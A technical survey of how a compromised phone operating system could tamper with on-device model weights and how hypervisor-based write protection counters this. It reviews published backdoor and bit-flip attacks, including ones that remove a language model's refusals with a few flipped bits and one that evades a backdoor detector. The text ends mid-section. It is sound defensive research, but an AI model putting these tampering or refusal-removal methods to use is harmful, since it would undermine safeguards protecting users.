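# Protecting machine learning models on phones from modification by a compromised operating system

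## How a phone runs a model, and who can change its weights

A machine learning model consists of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and a description of the calculation that combines them with an input. Many apps now run models on the phone itself, which keeps personal data off remote servers, gives faster answers and works without a network. The phone's ordinary operating system manages the storage and memory that hold the model, so whoever controls that operating system can normally overwrite the model.

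The *host OS* is the phone's ordinary operating system, Android or iOS, including its kernel, the core program that allocates memory and drives the devices for all apps. A *compromised OS* is a host OS whose kernel an attacker controls, so the attacker can read and write any memory that a more privileged layer does not protect. *Weight tampering* means changing the weights of a model already in use. It requires no retraining, and changing a few weights can be enough to change the model's answers. *Write protection* forbids writes to certain memory and is enforced by a layer that the host OS cannot control.

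### From the stored file to the answer

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, divides the system into an input layer, the model file, the runtime that executes the model, and the hardware underneath. Weights can be transferred or modified in any of the last three.

An assistant app might be built on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly published language model with about eight billion weights. The developer packs the weights, the order of operations and extras such as a vocabulary into a file, in a mobile format such as LiteRT, Core ML or ExecuTorch. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for protecting language models on mobile devices, puts the weights alone at 7.5 gigabytes when each takes eight bits, or one byte. Overwriting one of those bytes changes a number in the calculation.

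A model file reaches the phone inside the app's package, as a later download, or as part of a system service that several apps share. Once it is stored, the host OS's file permissions determine which programs may write to it, but an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass those permissions. An attacker can also modify the package before anyone installs it. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who extracts a traffic-sign model from an app, adds a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose) and reassembles the app with the altered model.

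When the user opens the assistant, the inference runtime, the library that executes the model, asks the kernel to load the file into memory. If the developer encrypted the file, the runtime then decrypts it. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which presents another protection design, points out that the decrypted weights are at risk of being copied from memory during inference. A compromised OS can also overwrite them there. It can also give the runtime different bytes from those in storage, because every read of the file passes through the kernel.

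The runtime then allocates working buffers and assigns each operation to the CPU, the graphics processor (GPU) or the neural processing unit (NPU), the phone's accelerator for running models. It may first rearrange the weights into a layout that suits the chosen processor. The rearranged copy is as exposed as the original, and a check on the file does not cover it. Huang and colleagues therefore call for protecting every form a model takes on the device, including copies that exist only while the model runs.

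An accelerator such as an NPU gives the attacker another way to change which weights the model uses. It fetches weights from addresses that its driver supplies, and the driver is normally part of the host kernel. The attacker can therefore alter the weights, or leave them intact and point the NPU at other ones. Running the model on the CPU alone prevents this redirection but is much slower. On the development board that Wu and colleagues used, processing a prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) took 1.94 seconds with the NPU and 30.06 seconds with the CPU alone.

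How long a change lasts depends on where the attacker makes it. A change to the model file affects every later session, while a change in memory lasts only until the phone reloads the weights. That may be soon, since phones often lack the memory to keep a large model loaded and must read it again for each use. Each reload also gives a compromised OS another chance to substitute different weights.

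*Model integrity* means that inference uses exactly the weights, computation graph and settings the developer released. The definition includes the graph and settings because an attacker can alter the output without changing any weights, for example by skipping an operation or changing a scaling factor.

### The layers beneath the kernel

Phones use Arm processors, which run software at four privilege levels called exception levels. According to Android's *AVF architecture*, apps run at EL0, the least privileged, and the kernel runs at EL1. EL2 is for a hypervisor, software that controls which physical memory each system on the phone may use. EL3 is for the secure monitor, the firmware that switches the processor into and out of its isolated mode. A compromised OS controls EL1 and everything at EL0, so only EL2, EL3 or the hardware can enforce restrictions on it.

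The hypervisor controls memory access mainly through the second stage of address translation. When the assistant app reads a weight, it uses a virtual address. A stage-1 page table, which the kernel writes, converts this into an intermediate address. A stage-2 page table, which the hypervisor writes, converts the intermediate address into a physical one and sets the access permissions for that page. A compromised OS can change its stage-1 tables freely, but a write still fails if the stage-2 entry forbids it. In pKVM, Android's own hypervisor, the host's stage-2 table leaves addresses unchanged and only controls access. When the host attempts a forbidden access, the hypervisor returns a fault that either ends the responsible process or crashes the kernel.

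A hypervisor alone does not guarantee any of this. KVM, the Linux hypervisor from which Google's engineers built pKVM, traditionally switched stage 2 off while the host kernel ran, so the host could reach every guest's memory.

Stage-2 tables restrict only the processor's access to memory. Cameras, modems, storage controllers and NPUs can bypass the processor and read and write memory through direct memory access (DMA), so a compromised OS can use one of these devices to write to memory that the processor is blocked from changing. On Arm, the system memory management unit (SMMU) restricts these devices with its own page tables. Android requires a unit of this kind for every DMA-capable device in a phone that runs pKVM. The NPU needs DMA to read model weights, so the SMMU must allow those reads while preventing every device, including the NPU, from changing the weights.

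TrustZone, an older barrier that Arm built into the chip, divides the system into a normal world, where the host OS runs, and a secure world with its own small operating system. Software in the secure world can access everything, but software in the normal world cannot access the secure world's memory or devices. The secure world is the usual *trusted execution environment* (TEE) on phones, an environment whose memory and code are isolated from the host OS. It suits small tasks such as guarding keys. Wang and colleagues describe a memory controller that protects eight regions, each of which must be physically contiguous. This makes it poorly suited to gigabytes of weights that are loaded and unloaded. Wu and colleagues report that phones also leave the NPU in the normal world. Android's *Why AVF?* argues that with only two worlds, each new secure service enlarges the secure world's attack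 surface, and a flaw there is likely to compromise the whole device.

Google's alternative is the *protected virtual machine* (pVM), which Android's overview defines as a virtual machine that stays isolated even if the host OS is compromised. The host donates pages of memory to the pVM, and the hypervisor records the change of owner. The host's stage-2 table then blocks the host from reading or writing those pages until the hypervisor has wiped and returned them, unless the pVM shares them back. Protecting the weights only from modification is a weaker requirement, since the host OS may still read them and even run the model, as long as nothing it controls can change them.

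A malicious host could still use the secure world to get around the hypervisor. Host software passes memory addresses to the secure world when it requests services, so the malicious host could pass the address of a page it is not allowed to access and have trusted software write to it. pKVM therefore intercepts the host's calls to TrustZone and checks requests to share memory.

### The right weights, secret or not

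Android's *Security* uses the three standard security terms. Confidentiality limits who can access information, integrity is the assurance that the information is trustworthy and accurate, and availability is reliable access for people entitled to it.

Model weights can need protection from modification even when they aren't secret. Anyone can download the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, but an attacker could still alter the copy on a phone so that the assistant recommends a fraudulent payment page. Encryption can also keep weights secret without reliably detecting changes to them. The storage that Android encrypts for a pVM keeps its contents confidential, but when someone outside tampers with a block, the system inside receives garbage and no explicit error. The storage also doesn't prevent someone from replacing a single block with an older version. Garbage is easy to notice in a document, but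 in a file of weights it is just more numbers, and the model may well run on them.

Research leans heavily towards keeping models secret. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that about a quarter of the attack papers, but half of the defence papers, concern intellectual property. *TZ-LLM* is typical in aiming to stop users from copying proprietary models. It places the weights in secure memory, which also keeps the host OS from writing to them there, but the paper claims confidentiality and treats interference with NPU jobs as a way to leak parameters. *FlexServe* lists both the integrity and the confidentiality of weights as goals. A result on theft can therefore apply to tampering too, but only where the mechanism blocks writes as well as reads, which has to be checked in each case.

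Availability is mostly impossible to protect, because the host OS schedules the processor, even for a pVM, and can keep the model from ever running. Both *TZ-LLM* and *FlexServe* leave denial of service out of scope. A user can tell that something is wrong when an assistant fails to start, but not when it answers from altered weights.

Training data poisoning and adversarial inputs produce similar symptoms to weight tampering but need different defences. In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples that teach the model the wrong thing before the developer releases it. Integrity only means that the weights match what the developer released, so write protection would preserve the poisoned model. Some papers confusingly call weight tampering "weight poisoning". Adversarial inputs exploit the weights without changing them. For example, a sticker can make a correct vision model misread a road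 sign. An attacker can add a backdoor through either training or tampering, but write protection only addresses tampering.

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists only theft attacks for an adversary inside the running system; the attacks it lists that alter a model target its packaged form. Since the survey defines that adversary as also able to interfere with execution, the absence of attacks that alter a running model reflects a gap in the literature it gathered. It is not evidence that models in memory are safe.

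### Four attackers

| Attacker | What the attacker can write to | Does write protection of weights address this? |
|---|---|---|
| Another app | Its own files and memory, and any model file left in shared storage | Hardly needed for memory while the kernel keeps apps apart; if the app breaks the kernel, the third row applies |
| The app's own user, on a rooted phone | The app's files and memory, and usually the kernel; after unlocking the bootloader, also the partitions that hold the hypervisor | Yes while the bootloader stays locked, no afterwards |
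| A compromised kernel | All files, memory and device settings that no stronger layer protects, directly or by DMA | Yes, this is the central case |
| Someone with physical access and equipment | Storage and memory chips and the connections between them | No |

On a rooted phone, the owner has gained administrator rights that the host OS normally withholds; the iPhone equivalent is a jailbreak. *TZ-LLM* treats this owner as the main adversary, one who wants to steal the model. Owners have less reason to sabotage a model that serves them, but they may gain from altering one that somebody else relies on, such as a bank's identity check. An owner who unlocks the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, can also replace the hypervisor, and Android no longer trusts pKVM to uphold its guarantees on such a phone. A bank's server can detect the unlocked state through attestation,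 a statement of what the phone has loaded, signed by trusted hardware or firmware.

Neither TrustZone design tries to defend against physical attackers. Wang and colleagues say they exclude these attackers because TrustZone does not enforce memory encryption.

Write protection makes the most difference against a compromised kernel. Wu and colleagues make the usual assumption that the kernel starts out benign, with its initial code verified by secure boot (a chain of signature checks at start-up), and that the attacker takes it over later through a bug. Android's design follows the same order. The kernel helps install pKVM while it is still trusted, then drops to EL1 and is never trusted again. If an attacker takes over the kernel after this point, the stage-2 tables are already in place.

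### Why designers expect the kernel to fail

Wu and colleagues justify the assumption with two figures. The Linux kernel, which Android uses, has 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security flaws). They took the first number from a hosting company's blog and the second from a third-party database.

Published line counts support this size. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports 40,063,856 lines in the first test release of Linux 6.14, twice as many as in 2015. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) reports that the total had passed 43 million by July 2026. According to OSTechNix, that figure is a raw count of the lines in every file in the source tree, including code for many machines that are not phones.

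When the Linux kernel team issued its ten-thousandth CVE number, kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman published the team's own count of flaws, with 9,746 CVEs assigned and 254 rejected. The assigned count is within ten of the figure in *FlexServe*. The two counts come from different sources and probably different dates, so their agreement confirms little beyond the scale. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) reports another 2,308 in the first half of 2026, which would put the total near 12,000.

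It is less clear what such a count means. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page explains that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, so the team is "overly cautious" and assigns a CVE number to every bug fix it identifies. A rebuttal carried by LWN, a Linux news site, says instead that the team keeps numbers to a minimum and reserves them for flaws with a possible security risk. Either way, a CVE here marks a possible weakness and seldom a demonstrated attack. The documentation adds that any one system uses only a small subset of the source tree, so many of these flaws cannot affect a given phone, and the total of twelve thousand CVEs overstates the number of ways to break into Android.

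The better argument is that device drivers, file systems, network protocols and schedulers all run in the kernel at EL1, with the same power over memory. A usable flaw in any of them can be enough to let an attacker change a model's weights. *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022), a set of slides by Google engineers for the Linux Plumbers Conference, lists machine learning among the uses that need isolation even from a kernel with a flaw like Dirty Pipe, which let an ordinary program overwrite files it was only allowed to read.

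Moving the rule to EL2 reduces the amount of code that must be correct. According to Android, the part of pKVM that enforces isolation has roughly 10 thousand lines, compared with 20 million for the kernel. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the kernel figure covers the whole source tree and no phone runs all of it, but if a phone used only a tenth of the tree, the ratio would still be two hundred to one. The full *trusted computing base*, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, also includes the bootloader that verifies the kernel image, the firmware at EL3, and secure-world software, which must itself respect the limits on memory access.

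## Experiments that change a model's weights while it runs

An attacker who writes random values into a model's memory usually ruins the model or makes no visible difference, and neither gives the attacker control over its answers. In experiments published since 2020, researchers have reduced the size of the deliberate change needed to control an image classifier's answers from hundreds of weights to a single bit.

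Most of these experiments install a backdoor, which the papers often call a Trojan, and measure two things. *Attack success* is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Normal accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and a backdoor that lowers it by several percentage points is easier to notice. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights.

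### Overwriting weights in another program's memory

The attack in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) came closest to what a compromised OS can do. The attacker has root or administrator rights on a Linux or Windows computer, white-box knowledge of the model and some training data. A separate program overwrites selected weights in the memory of the process running the model, leaving the model file on disk unchanged.

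The attacker computes the new weight values beforehand. The researchers copied some training examples, added the trigger to the copies and relabelled them with the target answer. For each weight, they then computed the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in that weight would move the model towards the target answer. They retrained only the weights with the largest gradients in each layer.

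They tested the attack on a malicious PDF detector, a handwritten digit classifier, a classifier of small photographs and a network that predicts a car's steering angle from road images. The smallest model had 107,400 weights and the largest, the photograph classifier, had 45.9 million. With patches of at most 100 adjacent weights per layer, the attack succeeded 97.0% to 99.9% of the time, and no model lost more than 2.1 points of normal accuracy. In the photograph classifier, these patches changed at most 3,200 weights, or 12.8 kilobytes out of 184 megabytes. Spreading 1,000 changes over only four of its layers still gave 92.8% success, but lowered normal accuracy by 2.9 points.

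Costales and colleagues kept the patches small because sending a whole new model over the network might alert an intrusion detector. On a phone, a small patch would also be quick to reapply each time the system reloads the weights.

The steering result is the hardest to interpret, though it looks the most alarming. Changing ten weights per layer, a hundred in all, gave 99.7% success, but the researchers counted any angle within about 30 degrees of the target as a success, and the unmodified network already met that standard on a third of the marked images. The digit reader is a cleaner test. It classified 8.9% of marked digits as a five, the target, before the patch and 98.6% after 100 weights per layer were changed. The attack failed with only ten adjacent weights per layer, reaching 24.3% success and lowering normal accuracy by 11 points.

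The patched models could also evade STRIP, a defence that runs alongside the model. STRIP blends each input with random images and measures how uncertain the predictions become, since inputs with a trigger tend to keep producing the same confident answer. The researchers added a penalty to the retraining that removed this difference in uncertainty. The digit reader then had 97.4% normal accuracy and 95.2% attack success, and its uncertainty looked ordinary.

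Costales and colleagues note that making the weights read-only should block the attack except in two cases. An attacker can alter the weights before they become read-only, because the program must first write them into memory. An attacker who runs code inside the process can also make them writable again. A hypervisor can prevent the second case by stopping the kernel from changing the permission. The first remains possible unless a trusted component checks the weights before locking them.

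### Making the model read other weights

*Deep-TROJ* (Ahmed, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) changes where the model reads its weights from and leaves the stored weights intact. If an attacker alters an entry in the page table that translates a program's addresses, the program reads a different block of memory and receives no warning.

The attack changes at most 640 weights, using only values that the model already contains. It selects five blocks of 128 weights where a change would help the attacker most, computes ideal values for them, and replaces each with the existing block that most resembles those values. It adjusts the trigger at the same time to suit the replacements.

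The researchers tested fifteen architectures with 8-bit weights, assuming a white-box attacker who also has training images. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on all nine models and lowered normal accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. It was slightly less effective on smaller models trained on smaller images, with success as low as 92.2% and an accuracy loss of up to 1.7 points. (The paper's text gives a smaller maximum loss than its results tables.) The triggers are conspicuous, by default covering 14% of a small image and nearly 11% of an ImageNet photograph. Shrinking the trigger to 8% of the image cut success on one model from 99.1% to 91.3%.

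The paper describes no run on real hardware and relies on earlier work for the claim that an attacker can corrupt page tables. It also models memory pages as unrealistically small. The experiment replaces 128 weights at a time, but an ordinary page holds 4,096 bytes, so one altered page-table entry would replace 4,096 eight-bit weights. The results therefore show that rearranging a model's own weights can create a backdoor, but not that a memory fault could produce that exact rearrangement. An attacker who controls the kernel has an easier task, because they can fill a page with any weights they choose and point an entry at it. Locking the original weights does not prevent this, so the protection also has to guard against redirected mappings.

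### How much one bit can change

The later attacks flip individual bits, and the effect of a flip depends on how the model stores its numbers. Full-precision models use 32-bit floating point, with one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number *e*, and 23 bits for a fraction *m*. The value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *m*).

The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2^−1, so *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the lowest exponent bit makes *e* 127 and the weight 1.5. Flipping the highest makes *e* 254 and the weight 1.5 × 2^127, about 2.6 × 10^38, which will outweigh every other number in the calculation and often make the result invalid.

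Models on phones more often use *quantised* weights, which are small whole numbers that share a scaling factor. In the common 8-bit format, called two's complement, the top bit counts as −128 and the others count as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123.

Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5 and is stored as 127, one step is about 0.004, and a flip of 128 steps changes a weight of 0.02 to −0.48. The new value has the wrong sign and its magnitude is about 25 times too large, but other weights in the group are just as large, so the calculation continues without an obvious error.

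Quantisation thus limits the damage from changing a single weight. An attacker can still change many weights, or alter the scaling factor, which is usually a floating-point number and affects every weight in its group. Using fewer bits does not protect the model further. A 4-bit weight runs from −8 to 7, so flipping its top bit moves it by eight steps, but each step is about 18 times as large as in the 8-bit format. The weight therefore shifts by roughly the size of the largest weight in the group, as in the 8-bit format.

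### Flipping bits without knowing the whole model

*Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the white-box assumption. Its attack, Groan, targets image models with a public encoder, which turns the image into a list of features, and a private decoder, which turns the features into a label. The attacker knows the encoder's weights but not the decoder's, has a modest set of suitable images, and can submit images to the complete model and see the labels.

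Groan first trains a substitute for the hidden decoder on the model's answers to 3,000 or 15,000 queries. It queries the model with pictures near the boundary between two labels because these reveal the most about how the decoder assigns labels. It then alternates between improving the trigger and choosing the next bit to flip in the encoder.

The researchers tested Groan on six models with 8-bit weights. It needed between 11 and 136 bit flips, reached success rates of 84.7% to 93.1% and lowered normal accuracy by 1.0 to 4.6 points. The largest model, a vision transformer with 632 million weights, required flipping 136 of its roughly five billion bits. When the researchers trained the substitute on random queries instead, success rates on the three smaller models fell to between 54% and 67%.

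Hiding part of a model made the attack harder but did not prevent it, which is relevant to protections built against theft. The attacker knew every weight in the encoder, however, so Groan gives little indication of how well an attack would work against an entirely secret model.

Groan's attacker runs a program without special rights and cannot write to the weights. The attacker instead flips bits in them using Rowhammer, a fault in which rapid access to one row of memory disturbs bits in neighbouring rows. Only some memory cells are vulnerable, and each can be flipped in only one direction. Groan uses at most one of these cells per page. On the test machine, which had DDR4 memory (a type common in desktops and servers), the researchers found 80,048 bits they could flip.

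### One bit

Because precise faults are hard to produce, Li, Meng and colleagues looked for a backdoor that needs only one (*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, 2025). Their attack, OneFlip, flips one bit in the exponent of a weight stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. The attacker has white-box access to the model and 1,024 ordinary images.

OneFlip alters one weight in the last layer, where each weight links one feature to one possible answer. Most weights there lie between −1 and 1. The attack selects a positive weight that flipping a single exponent bit will raise to between 1 and 2, such as from 0.75 to 1.5. It avoids the highest exponent bit because flipping that would produce a huge value and ruin the model. The altered weight is larger than its neighbours, but with ordinary inputs the feature feeding it is too weak for this to matter. The attacker then computes a trigger that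 makes the feature very strong. In the paper's example, the feature rises from 0.1 to 10. Multiplied by the altered weight of 1.5, it adds 15 to the score of the attacker's answer, which is usually enough to beat all the others.

The attack needs both the trigger and the bit flip. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the trigger alone succeeded 14.3% of the time and the flip alone 10.2%, which is about what chance would give. Together they succeeded 99.96% of the time. The attacker also has many weights to choose from, since 789 of the 5,120 in that model's last layer had the right bit pattern. Li and colleagues kept only the pairs of weight and trigger that worked on all the attacker's images, so their averages describe only attacks already selected for success.

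| Experiment | Models | Attacker's knowledge | Size of change | Attack success | Loss of normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costales and colleagues | Four, 32-bit | White-box, some training data | Up to 100 weights per layer | 97.0–99.9% | Up to 2.1 points |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Fifteen image classifiers, 8-bit | White-box, training images | Five blocks of 128 weights | 92.2–100% | Up to 1.7 points |
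| *Tossing in the Dark* | Six image classifiers, 8-bit | Encoder only, plus queries | 11–136 bits | 84.7–93.1% | 1.0–4.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | Four image classifiers, 32-bit | White-box, 1,024 images | One bit | 99.3–99.96% | Up to 0.16 points |

The rows differ in model, trigger and number of weights, so they don't show steady progress on one task. OneFlip's single-bit attack also depends on the floating-point exponent, which 8-bit integers lack.

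Retraining a model after release made the attack less successful on average but did not reliably stop it. Li and colleagues trained their models for five more rounds and let the attacker try neighbouring bits of the same weights. Average success on CIFAR-10 dropped to 13%, but the best pair still reached 99.9%, which is enough for an attacker who can find that pair.

### Removing a language model's refusals

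In a language model, an attacker can target the model's refusals of harmful requests, which has a broader effect than causing one wrong label. Developers train assistants to refuse such requests, and the refusals depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behaviour. An attack that removes the refusals, called a jailbreak, normally relies on a cleverly written prompt. Changing the weights removes them for every user and every prompt until the system reloads the model.

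In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) flipped between 5 and 25 bits in each of ten openly published models, whose weights were stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The altered models complied with 80% to 98% of harmful test requests and stayed about as useful for other work. Most of the effect came from flipping exponent bits. One such flip can change a weight from −0.1094 to −7,168 in this format.

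When the researchers searched for bit flips that only made the model begin with an agreeable phrase, some models repeated "sure" endlessly and others agreed and then refused. They therefore used complete harmful answers, written by a model without safety training, as the target. They also had to search one flip at a time, because each flip changes the effect of the next. For a model with seven billion weights, the search took about nine days on one graphics processor. An attacker needs to run the search only once, on their own machine, and can then use the result against every phone that runs the same weights in the same format.

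The 16-bit format is the easiest target. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) compared four formats on three models small enough to plausibly run on a phone. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered after 0, 25 and 150 bit flips.

| Number format | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4-mini |
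|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 13.2 / 86.8 / 84.9 | 4.4 / 79.2 / 93.1 | 5.7 / 91.8 / 86.8 |
| 8-bit floating point | 14.5 / 13.2 / 57.2 | 3.8 / 3.1 / 1.3 | 5.0 / 17.0 / 66.7 |
| 8-bit integer | 17.6 / 51.6 / 86.2 | 5.0 / 25.8 / 74.2 | 5.7 / 32.1 / 79.9 |
| 4-bit integer | 16.4 / 84.3 / 84.9 | 6.3 / 41.5 / 84.9 | 8.2 / 80.5 / 81.1 |

Both 8-bit formats slowed the attack, and 8-bit floating point stopped it on Llama 3 8B. The 4-bit format gave little protection on two of the three models. That matters on phones, where 4-bit weights are attractive because they take half the memory of 8-bit ones.

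These percentages depend on which automated judge classifies the answers as harmful. Of the three that Zahran and colleagues tried, one labelled 59.7% of answers from the unmodified 8-bit floating-point Llama 3 8B as harmful, while the other two each labelled less than 4% as harmful. The table is convincing evidence of the large increases, but not of small differences between formats.

A second experiment by Zahran and colleagues is more relevant to a compromised kernel. They changed whole weights, one at a time, instead of flipping bits. Changing five weights raised the share of harmful answers from 13.2% to 83.0% in the 16-bit Llama 3.2 3B, and from 5.7% to 82.4% in Phi-4-mini. The larger Llama needed ten changes to reach 74.2%. The attack again failed on its 8-bit floating-point version, even after 150 changes. But the search had a tight limit on the number of changes, and an attacker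 with kernel access has no such limit.

The researchers also removed refusals from two 16-bit models and then quantised them. At 8 bits, the models gave nearly as many harmful answers as they had at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the rate of harmful answers fell from 84.9% to 39.6% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 86.8% to 62.3% in Phi-4-mini. Quantising a model after someone has tampered with it therefore doesn't reliably undo the damage.

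Other attacks on language models aim to make the answers wrong. The *SBFA* attack (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below the accuracy of random guessing on two standard tests with a single bit flip, in both a 16-bit floating-point and an 8-bit integer format. Zahran and colleagues needed dozens of flips to remove the refusals from an 8-bit model. Earlier attacks on floating-point models often created enormous weights that caused visible numerical errors. SBFA keeps the altered weight within the normal range for its layer, so a check for implausible values would miss it.

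*SilentStriker* (2025) describes an attack that makes a language model's answers incorrect but keeps them fluent, because a model that fails a simple test soon arouses suspicion. *TFL* (2026), which proposes a more targeted attack, counts only a few studies that corrupt language models this way, so there is much less evidence for them than for image classifiers.

### What carries over to a phone

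None of the experiments with a documented test machine ran on a phone. Costales and colleagues used ordinary computer operating systems, Groan ran on server hardware, and OneFlip ran on two desktops. Zahran and colleagues altered their models on data-centre graphics processors. Coalson and colleagues produced real memory faults on a workstation graphics card and removed the refusals of five models, with success rates of 69% to 91%. *SilentStriker* targets small devices and argues that they usually lack error-correcting memory. That is a reason to expect the attack to work on them, but it still needs to be tested there.

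Huang and colleagues call TYPHON the first practical attack on the weights of on-device models, but they list it with attacks on the packaged model, so it belongs with the evidence on altered model files in apps.

Most of these results should also apply to phones. The same weights in the same format give nearly the same answers on any processor, so a change that installs a backdoor in a model on a server should do the same on a phone. It is less certain that an attacker could make the change, because they would have to find the right weights in whatever layout the phone's runtime uses. None of these studies demonstrated that step, though it requires only reverse engineering and no new weakness in the model.

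The attackers in most of these papers are weaker than a compromised kernel. Coalson and colleagues assume that the host OS is sound and keeps programs apart, so their attacker has to use memory faults. Li and colleagues judge the practical risk of OneFlip to be low because companies often keep their models confidential and the attacker's program must run on the same machine as the model. On a phone with a compromised kernel, both obstacles disappear, since the kernel can read the weights and already runs on the same machine.

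A compromised operating system can also write the new values directly. It doesn't need vulnerable memory cells or a search for the smallest possible change, and it could replace the entire model with a retrained copy of the same size. The small number of changes in these experiments matters mainly because it shows that write protection has to cover all the weights. Protecting only the last layer, where OneFlip makes its change, would not stop Groan, which never touches the decoder, or *Deep-TROJ*, which changes blocks in earlier layers.

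An attacker can also change the program that uses the weights. Developers increasingly compile a model into an executable, which combines its operations into machine code. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in that code instead of the weights. According to Chen's slides, their tests on DDR4 memory needed about 1.4 flips on average to destroy a model's accuracy, compared with about 12 for an earlier attack on weights, and their attacker did not need to know the weights.

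## Studies of models found in real apps

Most of the attacks described so far start from a copy of the target model. An attacker can usually get a phone model by downloading the app that contains it. Researchers have searched app stores to find out how developers store their models. These searches count encrypted files, so they measure secrecy. Several teams also altered the models they found, which tests tampering directly, though most worked on their own copies of the apps.

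### How many apps leave their models unencrypted

For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores. Of these, 1,468 ran models on the phone, and 602 (41%) of those stored their models unencrypted. About two-thirds of the sample came from one Chinese store, 360 Mobile Assistant, so the unencrypted share on Google Play alone could be quite different.

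The team's scanner, ModelXRay, unpacked each app without running it. It searched the app's compiled libraries for words associated with machine learning frameworks, then looked for model files by name and folder, ignoring very small files. To detect encryption, it measured each file's entropy, the unpredictability of its bytes on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted data looks random and scores almost 8, while unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5. ModelXRay used a threshold of 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which can score just as high.

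In a test on 438 labelled apps, ModelXRay missed 30 of the 219 that used machine learning, a false negative rate of 14%. The paper reports 6.8% because it divides the misses by all 438 apps. The missed apps used uncommon frameworks, and their developers may protect models more or less often than others do, so the true unencrypted share could be higher or lower than 41%.

Many encrypted models were also easy to copy once the app was running. A second tool, ModelXtractor, ran the apps on a phone and copied the decrypted models from memory. The paper's headline figure is a success rate of 66% of the apps with protected models. It also gives a lower figure of 43%, which counts the 347 apps that contain the 18 distinct models the tool extracted.

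This result is about theft, but when hundreds of apps share a few models, an attacker who has worked out a harmful change to one model can also reuse that change in every app that contains the model.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more recent count in *THEMIS*, a paper on watermarking. They downloaded 63,121 apps from Google Play and found 403 with models in TFLite, the format now called LiteRT. These apps contained 1,345 unencrypted models (98%) and 21 encrypted ones.

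The *THEMIS* figure counts models and the older one counts apps, so the two don't show that protection has become rarer since 2020. The *THEMIS* figure also covers only one framework, one store and app categories likely to use image recognition. The search relied on standard file names, so it may have missed encrypted models, which developers may well rename too. When Sun and colleagues checked 100 machine learning apps by hand, 24 followed no clear naming convention.

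Keyword searches also miss many AI apps. *LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to interpret the names of apps' components and identified 242% more AI apps than a keyword-based scanner. Its count includes apps that send requests to an online AI service, so it is unclear how many of the additional apps keep a model on the phone.

Phones also contain models that belong to the operating system. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple's system software and found readable weights in 368 of them (32%). The researchers recognised no encryption in any of the storage formats they examined, so the other two-thirds may also be unencrypted. The count of 368 is uncertain because, of the 281 separate weight files that contribute to it, 43 passed the test for readable weights only on samples in which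 every value was identical, which is weak evidence.

None of these surveys tested whether an app would detect a modified model. Whether a model is encrypted does not show whether the app checks its integrity.

### Why "read-only" models can still change

Papers on this subject often describe mobile models as read-only and inference-only, terms that describe the software developers use to run the models. The standard TFLite library loads a model file and runs it, but has no function for editing the weights or training them further. Any other program with write permission can still change the file.

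*THEMIS* made TFLite models editable with a procedure called Model Rooting. The researchers used the format's schema, a public description of how a file stores the model's operations and weights, to generate code that reads a model into ordinary program objects. They could then change any value and write the objects back out as a valid model file. This took less than 20 seconds on average for models of up to 30 megabytes, and about 130 seconds for models of 120 to 150 megabytes.

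Someone who only wants to replace weights with others of the same size can overwrite the bytes in place, without rebuilding the file. Agyemang and colleagues did this with one of Apple's models.

The lack of training functions is a more serious obstacle, because an attacker needs to know which weights to change. Costales and colleagues, who altered models in live memory, chose the weights using gradients, which a TFLite model cannot supply. But *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced REOM, a tool that converts TFLite models back into a form that supports gradients. It succeeded on 92.6% of 244 models. The researchers used the gradients to craft misleading inputs that succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 10% for earlier attacks developed on a similar model. An attacker could use the same gradients to choose which weights to change.

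### Adding a backdoor without training

*THEMIS* presents a way to choose new weights without gradients. The method is meant to let app stores mark a developer's model with a backdoor that has a secret trigger, so that the developer can later prove that a rival stole the model. Although the tool is a defence against theft, its tests also measure how easily someone can tamper with a model taken from an app.

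Their method changes one layer near the model's output. This layer multiplies its inputs *X* by a table of weights *W* and adds a fixed offset *b*, which gives a score for each possible answer:

*Y* = *XW* + *b*.

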